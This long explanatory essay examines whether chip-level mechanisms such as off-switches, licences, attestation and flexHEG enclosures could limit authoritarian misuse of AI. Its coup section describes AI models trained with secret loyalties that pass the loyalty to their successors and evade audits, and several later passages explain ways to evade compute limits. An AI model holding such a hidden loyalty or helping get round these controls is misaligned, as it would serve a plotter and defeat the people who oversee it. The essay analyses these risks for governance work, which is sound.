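# Can Hardware Constraints on AI Limit Authoritarian Misuse?

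## What the constraint is and whom it is meant to stop

A hardware constraint on artificial intelligence is a limit on what a computer chip will do, enforced by the chip or its casing rather than by law or contract. For example, a company's chips would shut down or fail to start if someone tried to use them to train a dangerous model that the law forbids. Researchers have proposed such constraints mostly to keep chips away from rival states and to let governments check compliance with AI agreements. A newer and more contested idea is that the same mechanisms could make AI hard to use for tyranny.

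The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to check the location of advanced AI chips, in order to stop smuggling to China. It is one of three chip-security bills that senators may add to the annual defence act, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, went much further. Its *AI 2040* recommends a future in which either the United States or China could eventually halt the chips in any AI data centre. Critics called that an Orwellian dystopia. The blogger Scott Alexander replied, in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, that the plan amounts to ordinary industrial regulation and that one of its purposes is to avert a global dictatorship.

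### Chips, models and signatures

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training and running large AI models. Researchers call computing power "compute" and measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chips, often Nvidia H100s. An H100 costs about $40,000, according to Astral Codex Ten.

During training, chips process an enormous amount of data and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Inference means running the finished model to get answers or actions. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, even without the maker's consent.

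*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. At $40,000 per H100, the training hardware would cost $400 million to $4 billion. The weights of the largest freely downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to hold them and cost $640,000, which a provincial police force could afford. Running the model for millions of people at once takes far more chips, but a limit that applies only to large training runs will not affect someone who already has the weights.

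Software is hard to restrict because it is easy to copy. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, and failed. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) identifies four ways in which chips are different. Large clusters are detectable, because they fill data centres that need heavy cooling and a great deal of electricity. Chips are excludable, because two people cannot use the same chip at once, whereas a file can be copied without depriving its owner of it. They are quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and look up their speed. And few firms can make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and in 2023 Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, the main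 kind of AI chip. But the paper warns that small specialised models, including military ones, could be dangerous even with little compute, and it lists the centralisation of power among the risks of governing AI through chips.

Nearly every design also needs cryptographic signatures so that a chip can recognise a genuine order. A signer keeps one number secret, the private key, and hands out a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to sign a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature is real and that nobody has changed the message since, but cannot produce a signature of their own. If the manufacturer builds the public key into a chip, the chip can check permissions without an inspector present. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes an off-switch that works this way and adds a fresh random number to each check so that the chip's owner cannot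 reuse an old licence. Whoever holds the private key decides which chips run, and much of the dispute over hardware constraints is about who that should be.

### Why rulers need other people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar gave the fullest account of the fear behind the constraint in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, an institute that studies AI strategy. They start from the old observation that no dictator rules alone. Someone has to carry the guns, process the paperwork and keep the economy going, and any of those people can stall, leak or refuse.

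Davidson explained how coups work in a podcast interview, AXRP's *46* (2025). In a military coup, officers take power abruptly, and the outcome depends on what each soldier expects the other soldiers to do. Plotters therefore head for the radio station, because a credible announcement that the army has already changed sides can make it true. In an executive coup, an elected leader gradually removes the checks on the office, as happened in Venezuela, and has to keep the support of a coalition throughout. Both kinds need cooperation, which can be lost. Davidson gives the example of a military regime in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back.

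Forethought argues that advanced AI could end this dependence. The most overt way is singular loyalty, meaning AI workers that take orders from one person. A head of state who is also commander-in-chief could ask for military robots that obey the commander-in-chief, and the request would sound legitimate. In one of the report's scenarios, developers train a military system to follow both the law and the head of state but never specify which takes priority when they conflict. This gap can remain without anyone plotting to keep it, because a rival power is arming and the army is in a hurry.

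A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into a model, to serve one person or group. The person most likely to plant one is someone at the top of an AI company. A chief executive who had replaced most of the research staff with obedient AI could order it to train a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models could then train it into their successors, until a model with the loyalty was flying the army's drones. Researchers have built the first test models with secret loyalties, and the audits in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) mostly failed to detect them.

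Exclusive access means that a few people have AI far better than everyone else's at designing weapons, hacking and planning, even if nobody has tampered with any model's loyalties. The costs of frontier development already exclude most organisations, and a government might merge the remaining projects in the name of security. Once AI does the research, a short lead could become a very long one. The report cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that better software alone would produce three recent years' worth of AI progress in the first four months after AI research is fully automated.

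A plotter would not need the whole army. A few battalions have sometimes been enough when the rest stood aside. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that if 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter, and the other 90% defaulted to doing nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10% would be enough. A safeguard that blocks 90% of misuse might therefore still leave enough for a plotter to succeed.

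The link to hardware is that all these AI workers have to run on something. Forethought expects that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain, and every copy takes up chips that somebody owns, houses and powers. A ruler who no longer depended on soldiers would depend on compute instead. The hope behind hardware constraints is to make that second dependence as inconvenient as the first. (Forethought's own remedies lie mostly in rules for AI models and oversight of institutions, many of which, its authors concede, a powerful leader could remove.)

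How serious the threat is depends on whether AI surpasses top human experts at war, administration and strategy, and whether governments and armies then use it. It also depends on the lead staying in few hands, which is far from certain. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* shares Forethought's worry but allows that runaway progress might peter out, that those behind might catch up, or that commercial competition might give everyone equally good AI. It also describes how power could become concentrated without a coup. If AI companies came to supply most of a government's revenue, the government would lose its selfish reason to keep its citizens healthy and content. A chip that blocks forbidden computing jobs would not prevent this, because all the computing involved would be for ordinary business.

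### Three would-be tyrants, three misuses

Forethought is mainly concerned with people seizing power, whereas existing chip controls target foreign states that are already authoritarian. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes US and allied export controls as an attempt to limit adversaries' use of AI chips for military purposes and surveillance. Such a state has police, territory and an army, but is short of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s, so the Chinese share is equivalent to about a million. That is ten times the larger of Barnett's training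 figures, though it is divided among many separate firms. Huawei, a Chinese chipmaker, has also overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, at least by rated speed.

The government of the country where the AI is built is in nearly the opposite position. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute. All five are subject to American law. A would-be autocrat in Washington could therefore requisition plenty of chips, but would lack obedient people or a substitute for them.

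A company leader or insider has the weights and knows how the models work, but commands no army and may not own the hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Whoever owns the rented hardware can therefore cut off their access to it.

These three could misuse AI in different ways. One is surveillance and censorship, which needs no further breakthrough. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes targeted automated propaganda in this category. Another is replacing the soldiers and officials who could refuse orders, which is Forethought's subject. The last is dominating other states, which can follow from the second. Forethought points out that the leaders of a coup in the leading AI country could end up effectively controlling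 the rest of the world. Domination is also hard to prevent by banning particular abilities. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that an AI with no obviously threatening skills could still speed up research in general, and that the results might help one state dominate another.

Each cell of the grid below gives what a hardware constraint would have to manage in that case.

| | Surveillance and censorship | Replacing soldiers and officials | Dominating other states |
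|---|---|---|---|
| **Authoritarian state abroad** | Keep out even small numbers of chips, or control what they run | Survive in the hands of a state that can take the chips apart | Cap large clusters, including those made of domestic chips |
| **Government where the AI is built** | Bind the authority that writes the rules | Reach the chips in military data centres | Give other states a say over its chips |
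| **Company leader or insider** | Tell propaganda from ordinary traffic | Find a loyalty hidden in the weights | Let someone outside the company cut off its compute |

A constraint that works well in one cell of the table can be useless in another. Location checks like those in the Chip Security Act belong in the top row. They would alert US officials that a chip had turned up in Shenzhen, but they wouldn't stop the US government from using a chip in Virginia against Americans. A cap on training runs is most useful in the right-hand column, where an actor wants the strongest possible AI, and least useful in the left-hand column, where last year's model may be good enough.

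Off-switches show the problem most clearly. A bipartisan American bill described by James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the most powerful models throttled or shut down, with fines of up to $20 million a day. The bill could stop a rogue chief executive, but it puts no limit on the department. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, also complains that lawmakers have left unclear who would pull the switch, what it would shut off and when. Building rules into chips does not by itself solve the problem. The design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) would accept rules from anyone between the chip's owner and a quorum of states, meaning a set number of governments that must all sign. It restrains only the owner's customers if the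 owner sets the rules, but it might reach the middle row if several governments set them.

### What would count as a limit

To "meaningfully limit" misuse could mean to prevent it, delay it, raise its cost or make it visible. An argument that a constraint would do one of these may not show that it would do another.

Prevention is the most ambitious aim. An early memo on the idea, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), calls for chips designed so that "no player has the technical option of unilaterally violating" the agreed rules. It argues that penalties after the fact are worthless if the catastrophe ends enforcement. A successful coup largely fits that description, because the new ruler also takes control of prosecutions. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the available mechanisms, calls enforcement embedded in hardware largely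 theoretical so far.

Delay is easier to achieve, and its value depends on how fast AI methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a constraint holds some actor to a hundredth of the compute that today's best model took to train. That actor could match today's best model in a little over four years at the slow rate, or in about thirteen months at the fast rate. Most democracies would hold an election during the longer delay but might not during the shorter one.

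So far, export controls have more or less raised the cost of chips for Chinese buyers without cutting off the supply. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two leading supercomputers. A state that has to buy this way gets fewer chips for its money, which matters much more if it wants to watch everyone all the time than if its leader needs one modest cluster and would pay anything to stay in power.

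Information from a chip is useful only if someone who receives it can act on it. If a chip reports that it has moved, or that it is running code nobody approved, a board can dismiss an insider and foreign governments can impose sanctions on a state. Citizens whose ruler already controls the courts and the army may learn exactly what is happening but have nowhere to take the information. Before the ruler has that control, the same signal could matter a lot. If soldiers choose sides by guessing what other soldiers will do, public evidence that someone had just changed the rules on the army's chips might lead them to expect others to oppose the plotters, and so to oppose them too.

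## How a chip can be made to enforce a rule

Data-centre chips already contain many of the parts that a hardware constraint needs, because manufacturers added them for commercial reasons. A hospital that rents computers from a cloud company does not want the company's staff to read its records, and an AI developer does not want those staff to copy its model's weights. Proposals for governing AI mostly take these security features and add a way to block forbidden work, often with a casing that the owner cannot open without ruining the chip.

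### What current chips can check

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Nvidia fuses secret keys into each H100 at the factory. When the chip powers on, it loads its firmware, the low-level code that manages the chip, only if the firmware has a valid signature. Engineers call this secure boot. A chip with rollback protection also stores a minimum version number, which stops an owner from reinstalling an old signed version with a known flaw. So the owner of an H100 already lacks full control over it, though these checks don't restrict which AI models the owner can run.

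Attestation lets a chip prove to someone else what software it is running. The chip computes a hash of the software and signs it with a private key. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character of the software. A remote inspector can then compare it with the hash of an approved program.

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that keeps code and data hidden even from the machine's owner. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for running AI privately in the cloud, explains that users of such a system have to trust the hardware's manufacturer but not the cloud provider's system software.

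Until recently these protections covered one AI chip or one server at a time, which made them nearly useless for large training runs. Nvidia has since extended them to a whole rack in its Vera Rubin NVL72, which joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs into one trusted execution environment and encrypts the links between them. A customer can check the processors, network cards, firmware, drivers and running program against reference fingerprints that Nvidia supplies. Nvidia says the Vera Rubin chips are in full production. A training run on 10,000 GPUs would still need about 140 of these racks. In a talk at the CC Summit (2026), a conference on confidential computing, Nvidia presented a way to link several machines but said that attesting dozens of devices as one system was still a challenge.

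Even a single machine has weaknesses. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) points out that on Blackwell, the generation before Vera Rubin, the AI chip relies on a separate CPU to isolate its memory and verify its code. It adds that commercial products are not claimed to withstand physical attack.

A bigger problem for restraining an authoritarian government is that attestation only produces evidence and doesn't prevent any use of the chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of the flexHEG reports, note that a developer can always run different software with no guarantees built in. The developer would then have no certificate to show, which matters to a company whose regulator requires one but hardly matters to a secret police force.

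The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes an early attempt to move from evidence to control. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, worked with the start-up Mithril Security on a system for leasing out a valuable model. The borrower runs the model on its own computers, inside a trusted execution environment on an Intel processor, and gets the model's answers but cannot read the weights. The owner receives a reliable count of the borrower's usage and can shut the model off. The institute suggested that the United States could lease models to allies this way.

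The prototype ran on CPUs, which are slow for AI work, and the institute conceded that it still had to deal with some hardware attacks. The prototype also controls only the leased model, so if the owner shuts that model off, the borrower still has a working computer and can load something else.

### A second processor in a sealed box

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would control the computer itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes to seal each AI chip and its memory in a secure enclosure with a small auxiliary chip called the guarantee processor. In the most robust version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip must pass through the guarantee processor, which can record, encrypt or block it. This reduces the need to trust the AI chip or understand its internal workings. For a first version, Petrie and Aarne favour modifying the network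 card, because data between machines already passes through it and data-centre operators can replace it without a redesign of the AI chip.

The guarantee processor would be far weaker than the chip it monitors, so it could recheck only random samples of the chip's work. Petrie and Aarne suggest making it about as powerful as one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip, enough to recheck roughly 0.5% of the operations. If someone falsified 1,000 operations and could not predict which ones would be sampled, the processor would miss all of them only about once in 200 attempts.

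Suppose a rule forbids training a model with more than 10^26 operations. Counting the operations is complicated because chips in a cluster constantly pass intermediate results back and forth. Say chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back with a running total of 3,000. If A adds that total to its own 2,000, it counts its own operations twice and gets 5,000 instead of 3,000.

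In Petrie and Aarne's solution, every guarantee processor keeps a list of how many operations each contributing chip has performed. It attaches this list to any data it sends. When it receives another chip's list, it keeps the higher figure for each entry. The sum of the entries is the number of operations that could have influenced the result, and when that sum reaches the limit, the guarantee processor halts the work. For a million chips, the list takes about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data such chips normally exchange.

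Someone could evade the limit by stopping just short of it, saving the partly trained model, and feeding it into a "new" run disguised as training data. To counter this, the system could hash all incoming data and accept it only if an auditor has vouched for it or the hash is several months old. This would delay a determined actor but not stop it. Petrie and Aarne calculate that with a three-month wait, reaching 10^27 operations would take at least 30 months.

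The owner could bypass all of these checks by cutting the guarantee processor out of the circuit, so the design needs an enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure shows a later inspector that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive enclosure immediately wipes the chip's secret keys when it detects a breach, so that the chip can no longer sign attestations. Its walls might contain a fine mesh of conductors whose electrical properties change when someone drills through, and a battery could keep the sensors working if the owner cuts the power. The system could also destroy the chip, for example by discharging capacitors through it or by permanently altering thousands of microscopic fuses.

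The designers would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Otherwise anyone who gained control of the software could destroy other people's chips by the thousand.

Heat makes the enclosure awkward to build. A current AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to get through the barrier while drills and probes do not. It would be easier to enclose a whole rack, but then one successful break-in would free every chip inside, and technicians could not open the rack to replace a failed part. (Whether any enclosure would hold against a state's laboratories is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

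### Updates that the owner cannot decline

Rules become outdated and software has bugs, so the guarantee processor has to accept updates. Because an owner who prefers the old rules has a reason not to install updates, the flexHEG design would make them compulsory. If the guarantee processor went too long without one, perhaps three months, it would block the AI chip from operating.

This gives a great deal of power to whoever signs the updates, whether that is one government or several. David Dalrymple, who devised the original concept, wanted the rules to include limits on future rules, so that no later update could force chips to report on their owners. He and his co-authors now think this is probably infeasible, at least in early versions. Someone would have to define terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" in a formal language, then enforce those definitions with firmware that nobody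 could ever correct.

A more modest protection is a baseline ruleset, a list of computations that the chip will always perform even if its licence has lapsed. Its proposers compare it to a bill of rights. It might cover small clusters, or particular models that authorities have certified as safe. But if the baseline is strong enough to bind the authorities, they cannot reliably repair it. If someone finds a loophole, it stays open on every chip whose owner declines the fix.

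### One licence from request to expiry

James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, published in September 2025, proposes placing thousands of small security blocks throughout the AI chip itself, instead of using the separate guarantee processor. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, and stores a number called its usage allowance, which determines whether that operation can run.

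When the chip powers on, every allowance is zero and the chip cannot compute properly. Each block then generates a nonce, a single-use random number, from electrical noise in its circuits. The chip collects the nonces, about 10 kilobytes in total, and the owner sends them to the authoriser over the internet or on a storage device carried by hand.

If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for those nonces and sends it back. Each block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has wired into the circuit, and checks that the licence matches its own nonce. A licence for another chip, or an old one for the same chip, will fail the nonce check. If both checks pass, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.

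The block then subtracts one for each operation it performs. If a block performed a billion operations a second, a licence for one day of continuous work would have to add about 86 trillion to the allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts the piece of logic it controls, and the chip produces faulty results until the owner obtains another licence.

Under Petrie's scheme, a chip that receives no messages eventually uses up its allowance and stops. It would be simpler to leave chips running and send an "off" signal to any used to break the rule, but an owner could block the signal by unplugging the network cable or putting the machine in a shielded room, and the chip would run on indefinitely. Licences have to be temporary for the same reason, since no message can reliably revoke a permanent one.

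In Petrie's basic design, a licence runs out through use rather than on a set date, so an idle chip keeps its allowance as long as it has power. Petrie and Aarne warn that with this kind of counter, owners could save up operating time by leaving chips unused, and they suggest usage reports or a secure clock as remedies. A government that expected to lose its licences could save up time this way before doing whatever would make the authoriser withdraw approval. It would then need to keep the chips powered, since a power cut would reset every allowance to zero.

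The length of a licence determines how fast the switch works. With three-month licences, an owner who loses approval can keep using the chips for up to three months. Daily licences would stop the chips sooner, but a broken connection or a dispute at the authoriser's office could then stop hospitals and banks from working. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to leave time to restore communications. Officers could still seize power over a weekend before their chips stopped, but the new regime would soon need the authoriser's consent to keep its AI running.

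A milder version would slow the chip down. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a scheme from RAND, an American research organisation, in which a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. The paper compares this to Intel On Demand, Intel's commercial product for unlocking features of its processors.

The blocks would take up little room. Petrie estimates that each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5% of an H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers 40,000 transistors a tight limit once designers add protection against known attacks on such small circuits. But even if the blocks had to be several times larger, they would fill only a few per cent of the chip.

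### Limits on connections, and monitors outside the chip

Limiting the connections between chips can restrain large AI projects without anyone having to approve each use. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips that exchange data very quickly, so chips that can exchange data quickly with only a few others are of little use for training one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses a proposal to cap each chip's communication outside an authorised group below one gigabyte per second. By comparison, an H100 can exchange about 900 gigabytes per second with its neighbours.

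In the flexHEG version, encryption enforces the limit. The operator declares which chips will work together, and each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the permitted partners. It generates a key for its outgoing data and sends this key to those partners, encrypted so that only they can read it. Other chips can't decrypt the data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's traffic with its neighbours would take around 3% of its computing power.

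But developers are learning to train with slower connections. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights using machines on different continents, connected by ordinary internet links. The machines in one such project, INTELLECT-1, needed to synchronise only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether models trained this way can match the best ones, which are far larger. A developer trying to evade the rule could also split a system into several specialised models that hardly communicate, so that each group of chips would appear to be doing a small, permitted job.

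Cluster limits are designed not to restrict small-scale uses. The flexHEG proposal would exempt small clusters because anyone determined to misuse one could find enough unregulated chips to build it anyway. The sixteen H100s that a provincial police force might buy to run a downloaded model could well be exempt.

Some proposals involve monitoring the chip from outside without modifying it. Devices in the data centre can measure electricity use and network traffic, and software can use these measurements to infer what kind of work the chip is doing. In one set of tests, such software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cautions that nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against people trying to disguise their work. Data on electricity use alone is not enough to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing,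 such as climate simulation.

Inspectors could add seals and cameras like those they use at nuclear sites. Some Cold War seals reportedly proved breakable, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be hard to tamper with a large fraction of the chips in a data centre without anyone noticing. They believe a usable design could be ready in one to three years. External monitoring has the great advantage of working with chips already in service, but it can only raise an alarm, and a government that has expelled the inspectors can ignore it.

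### What a chip cannot see

If all of this worked, hardware could establish roughly where a chip is (by timing its replies to known servers), how much computing it has done, which other chips it has worked with and which program, model or data it has loaded. It might also prove that a data centre ran no secret jobs, if the recorded jobs add up to its full capacity.

None of this shows whether a use is repressive. The flexHEG paper gives the example of a program that looks for security holes in a computer system. The chip cannot detect whether its user wants to repair the holes or break in through them. A program that matches faces against a list does the same arithmetic whether the list contains missing children or people who attended a protest. Nor can a chip determine who ultimately benefits from a job.

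More intelligent monitoring would help only up to a point. Petrie and Aarne propose that a language model running locally could review a chip's activity for disguised work without sending the details to anyone. It might detect that a supposed weather simulation was really training an AI model. Detecting misuse would be much harder if a police department submitted only a list of numbered faces and kept the names, and its reason for wanting them, on paper.

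### Letting a chip run only approved models

Controlled deployment partly avoids this problem by leaving judgements about purpose to the AI model and its safeguards. The chip then has the easier task of preventing anyone from removing those safeguards.

A developer would train the model on chips that never release its weights unencrypted. To supply a customer, the guarantee processor would encrypt the weights with the public key of a particular chip in the customer's data centre, so that only that chip could decrypt them. The receiving guarantee processor would run the model only with its required safeguards, such as a filter that screens requests. The customer could use the model privately but could not copy or retrain it. If an official told the model to list dissidents to arrest, it might refuse, and the official could not edit the weights to make it comply.

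There are two locks, and they protect against different things. One ties the model to approved chips. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay from an American think tank, recommends this for exports, so that foreign buyers would get models that run only on chips with built-in guarantees. This keeps unauthorized people from getting a good model in a form they can edit, but it does not prevent a government from loading its own surveillance model onto the same chips.

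The other lock ties the chip to approved models. Petrie suggests that future licences could permit computation only for specific model weights. Under the flexHEG proposal, most chips meant for inference might normally run only certified work. This would be a real obstacle to repression, because a ministry could not simply switch to a more obedient model. But scientists and small companies would also need permission to run anything new on those chips. Certifiers would have to be careful too, since a certificate that nobody can revoke would remain valid even if the model later proved dangerous.

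Both locks depend on the auditors having judged the approved model correctly. A hash check shows that the model in the data centre is identical to the one the auditors examined. If someone planted a secret loyalty before the examination and the auditors missed it, the chip will protect the disloyal model from tampering. The check is much more useful against an insider who replaces the audited model with an altered one after approval.

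The flexHEG paper describes its ideas for military AI, which matters most in a coup, as more speculative. A guarantee processor inside a drone might prove to outsiders what limits its makers had programmed into the drone, perhaps including a rule against firing on the country's own citizens. But according to the paper, it would be very difficult to ensure that nobody swaps the chip for an ordinary one once a conflict begins.

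### How much of this exists

Secure boot, signed firmware, attestation and trusted execution environments are commercially available. Researchers have demonstrated an off-switch for a leased model running on Intel CPUs and built a flexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, as of April 2026 nobody had fabricated the full flexHEG design or the embedded off-switch, or tested either against physical attack. The survey rated 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Its ratings for the main ones in this section are below.

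| Rating in April 2026 | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' records, coarse power monitoring, physical inspection |
| Needs engineering but no new research | Location checks in software, chip registries, attestation built on commercial products |
| Needs research and development | Attestation that withstands a state, counting operations on the chip, flexHEG, embedded off-switches |
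| Speculative | Connection limits built into chips, training runs that several parties must approve |

How long the rest would take depends mainly on whether it needs new chips. Petrie and Aarne think a flexHEG system could be in use within two to four years if engineers can add it through a firmware update or extra parts. If it has to be built into the chips, they estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to change the leading designs, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones at the frontier of AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If a manufacturer seriously started at the end of 2026, the process would finish between about September 2030 and late 2034.

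*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* repeats a similar estimate from 2024 that the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. These are rough guesses about products that nobody has made. AI-assisted engineering could shorten the design work, but factories would still have to make the chips and data centres install them.

The IFP essay argues that chip companies are unlikely to develop the technology on their own. It recommends a three-year programme that would end with a mature prototype for industry to take over. The programme would cost about $30 million, which is small by the standards of the AI business and less than the price of a thousand H100s. Getting manufacturers to cooperate may be harder. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* warns that customers who want a security feature have to press for it while the manufacturer is still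 designing the chip.

Older chips will remain a gap for longer than these dates suggest. Petrie and Aarne estimate how long old chips will matter for the most advanced AI, but the chips will keep working after that. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that they will operate for years with limited guarantees or none. Today's chips that still work in 2034 will be able to run a surveillance model as well as they can now.

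## The case for chips that need the consent of several parties

Suppose manufacturers do build chips that stop working without a valid signature. Whoever holds the signing key could then shut down a rival's data centres, or keep their own running whatever they used them for. Several researchers would deal with this by splitting control among parties that distrust each other, so that none of them could change the rules alone. If that works, a would-be tyrant is back to needing other people, except that the people are now key holders instead of soldiers. The argument goes roughly like this:

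1. AI can replace the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation a ruler needs.
2. That AI runs on chips, and the chips are scarce.
3. Manufacturers can build chips that run only under certain rules.
4. The parties to an agreement can set up those rules so that none of them can change them alone.
5. So a would-be tyrant still needs other people's consent.

The parts of this case come from different writers, most of whom were worried about war or runaway AI rather than dictators. Perhaps the clearest link to tyranny is a footnote in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the third of the flexHEG reports. Aarne and Petrie write that if a country's military is largely AI-based, whoever controls the AI has de facto control of the country. Hardware guarantees might therefore be extremely valuable domestically, for keeping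 the military under democratic, civilian control. They don't pursue the subject further because it is beyond the scope of their report.

### What people dispute

The argument depends on a forecast that AI will be able to replace a ruler's helpers. Anyone who expects AI to stall, or armies to keep humans in charge, will reject that forecast. But if they are right, the ruler will still need soldiers, and the locks on the chips will merely have been unnecessary. Partial replacement is a bigger problem for the argument, because a ruler with good AI surveillance might get by with a tenth of the police and only a modest number of chips.

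Compute is scarce for now, but that may not last. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive and hard to produce. He thinks chips are easier to manage than uranium because they can contain their own security mechanisms. But he also cites research showing that the cost of the same computing performance fell about 30% a year, and that the computation needed for image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. If both trends held for the most capable AI, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $170,000 in five years, which a small company or any interior ministry could afford.

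Aguirre is fairly optimistic about chips that enforce rules on their use. He points out that phone makers already lock stolen phones remotely, and he believes the relevant AI chips have the hardware for a first version. According to the flexHEG proposal, the secure version should take years. Neither Aguirre nor the proposal claims that a chip can recognise repression.

Splitting control is technically the easiest part, since a chip can check five signatures almost as easily as one, but getting governments to agree to it is hard. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a global "Compute Pause Button" but explicitly does not assume that the political will exists. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, even the most powerful states could not easily abandon such an agreement overnight, but any state able to make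 chips could leave gradually by producing unrestricted ones. No state has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments could deliberately keep it that way. China, which already relies heavily on Huawei's chips, has a strong reason to refuse.

### Promises between states

Aarne and Petrie start with a state that is falling behind in AI but still has a powerful army. Its leaders may decide to use the army before their rival's lead becomes permanent. To reassure them, the leading state has to make a credible promise about its future behaviour, but there is no neutral third party that both sides would trust to enforce it. The chips are supposed to enforce the promise instead.

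One kind of promise is a balance-of-power guarantee, which stops any state from getting too far ahead. The states could cap the size of training runs, or the total compute in each other's data centres. They could also expect the leading state to share its best models irrevocably. These models would be locked to particular chips in the other states so that nobody could copy or retrain them.

The most direct version is a mutual veto. Each bloc would be able to disable much of the others' AI compute by refusing to sign operating licences. Aarne and Petrie don't expect anyone to use the veto regularly. Its purpose is to give lagging states enough leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology. (The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, under which either Washington or Beijing could halt the chips, has a similar structure.)

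A cap on training runs would leave a large loophole, because researchers would keep finding methods that get more capability from the same amount of computing. A state with more chips could run more AI researchers and find these methods faster. The list therefore also includes caps on what models can do, but those would require tests that a developer can't cheat, and nobody knows how to build such tests.

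Under the other kind of promise, a sovereignty guarantee, the leader keeps its lead but agrees not to use it to overpower anyone. It might promise not to develop technology that undermines other countries' nuclear deterrents, or not to deploy powerful offensive weapons. A drone controlled by a language model could perhaps learn the ordinary meaning of "offence" and "defence" and refuse to attack. Aarne and Petrie call this one of the most speculative ideas in their report. Proving that nobody was inventing a new way to disarm an enemy might require a state to open its entire research system to monitoring.

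Leading states would much prefer to give the sovereignty guarantee, because it requires them to give up less. Lagging states have good reason to hold out for a balance of power while they still have some bargaining strength. If they wait until an unforeseen weapon appears, they will be too far behind to insist on anything.

Both guarantees mainly protect countries from each other. A dictator who was content to rule at home could honour either of them for decades. The mutual veto would constrain such a dictator the most, because foreigners would have to sign the licences for the dictator's data centres. It would help only if those foreigners cared enough to refuse to sign, and if the army's chips needed the same licences.

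### How the signing would work

In the simplest version, the manufacturer would load each guarantee processor with the public keys of a few major states or blocs, which Aarne and Petrie call approvers. Changing the rules would require a signature from every approver, and if one refused, the old rules would stay in force. Smaller states could share a key and act as one approver, which would give them a reason to join.

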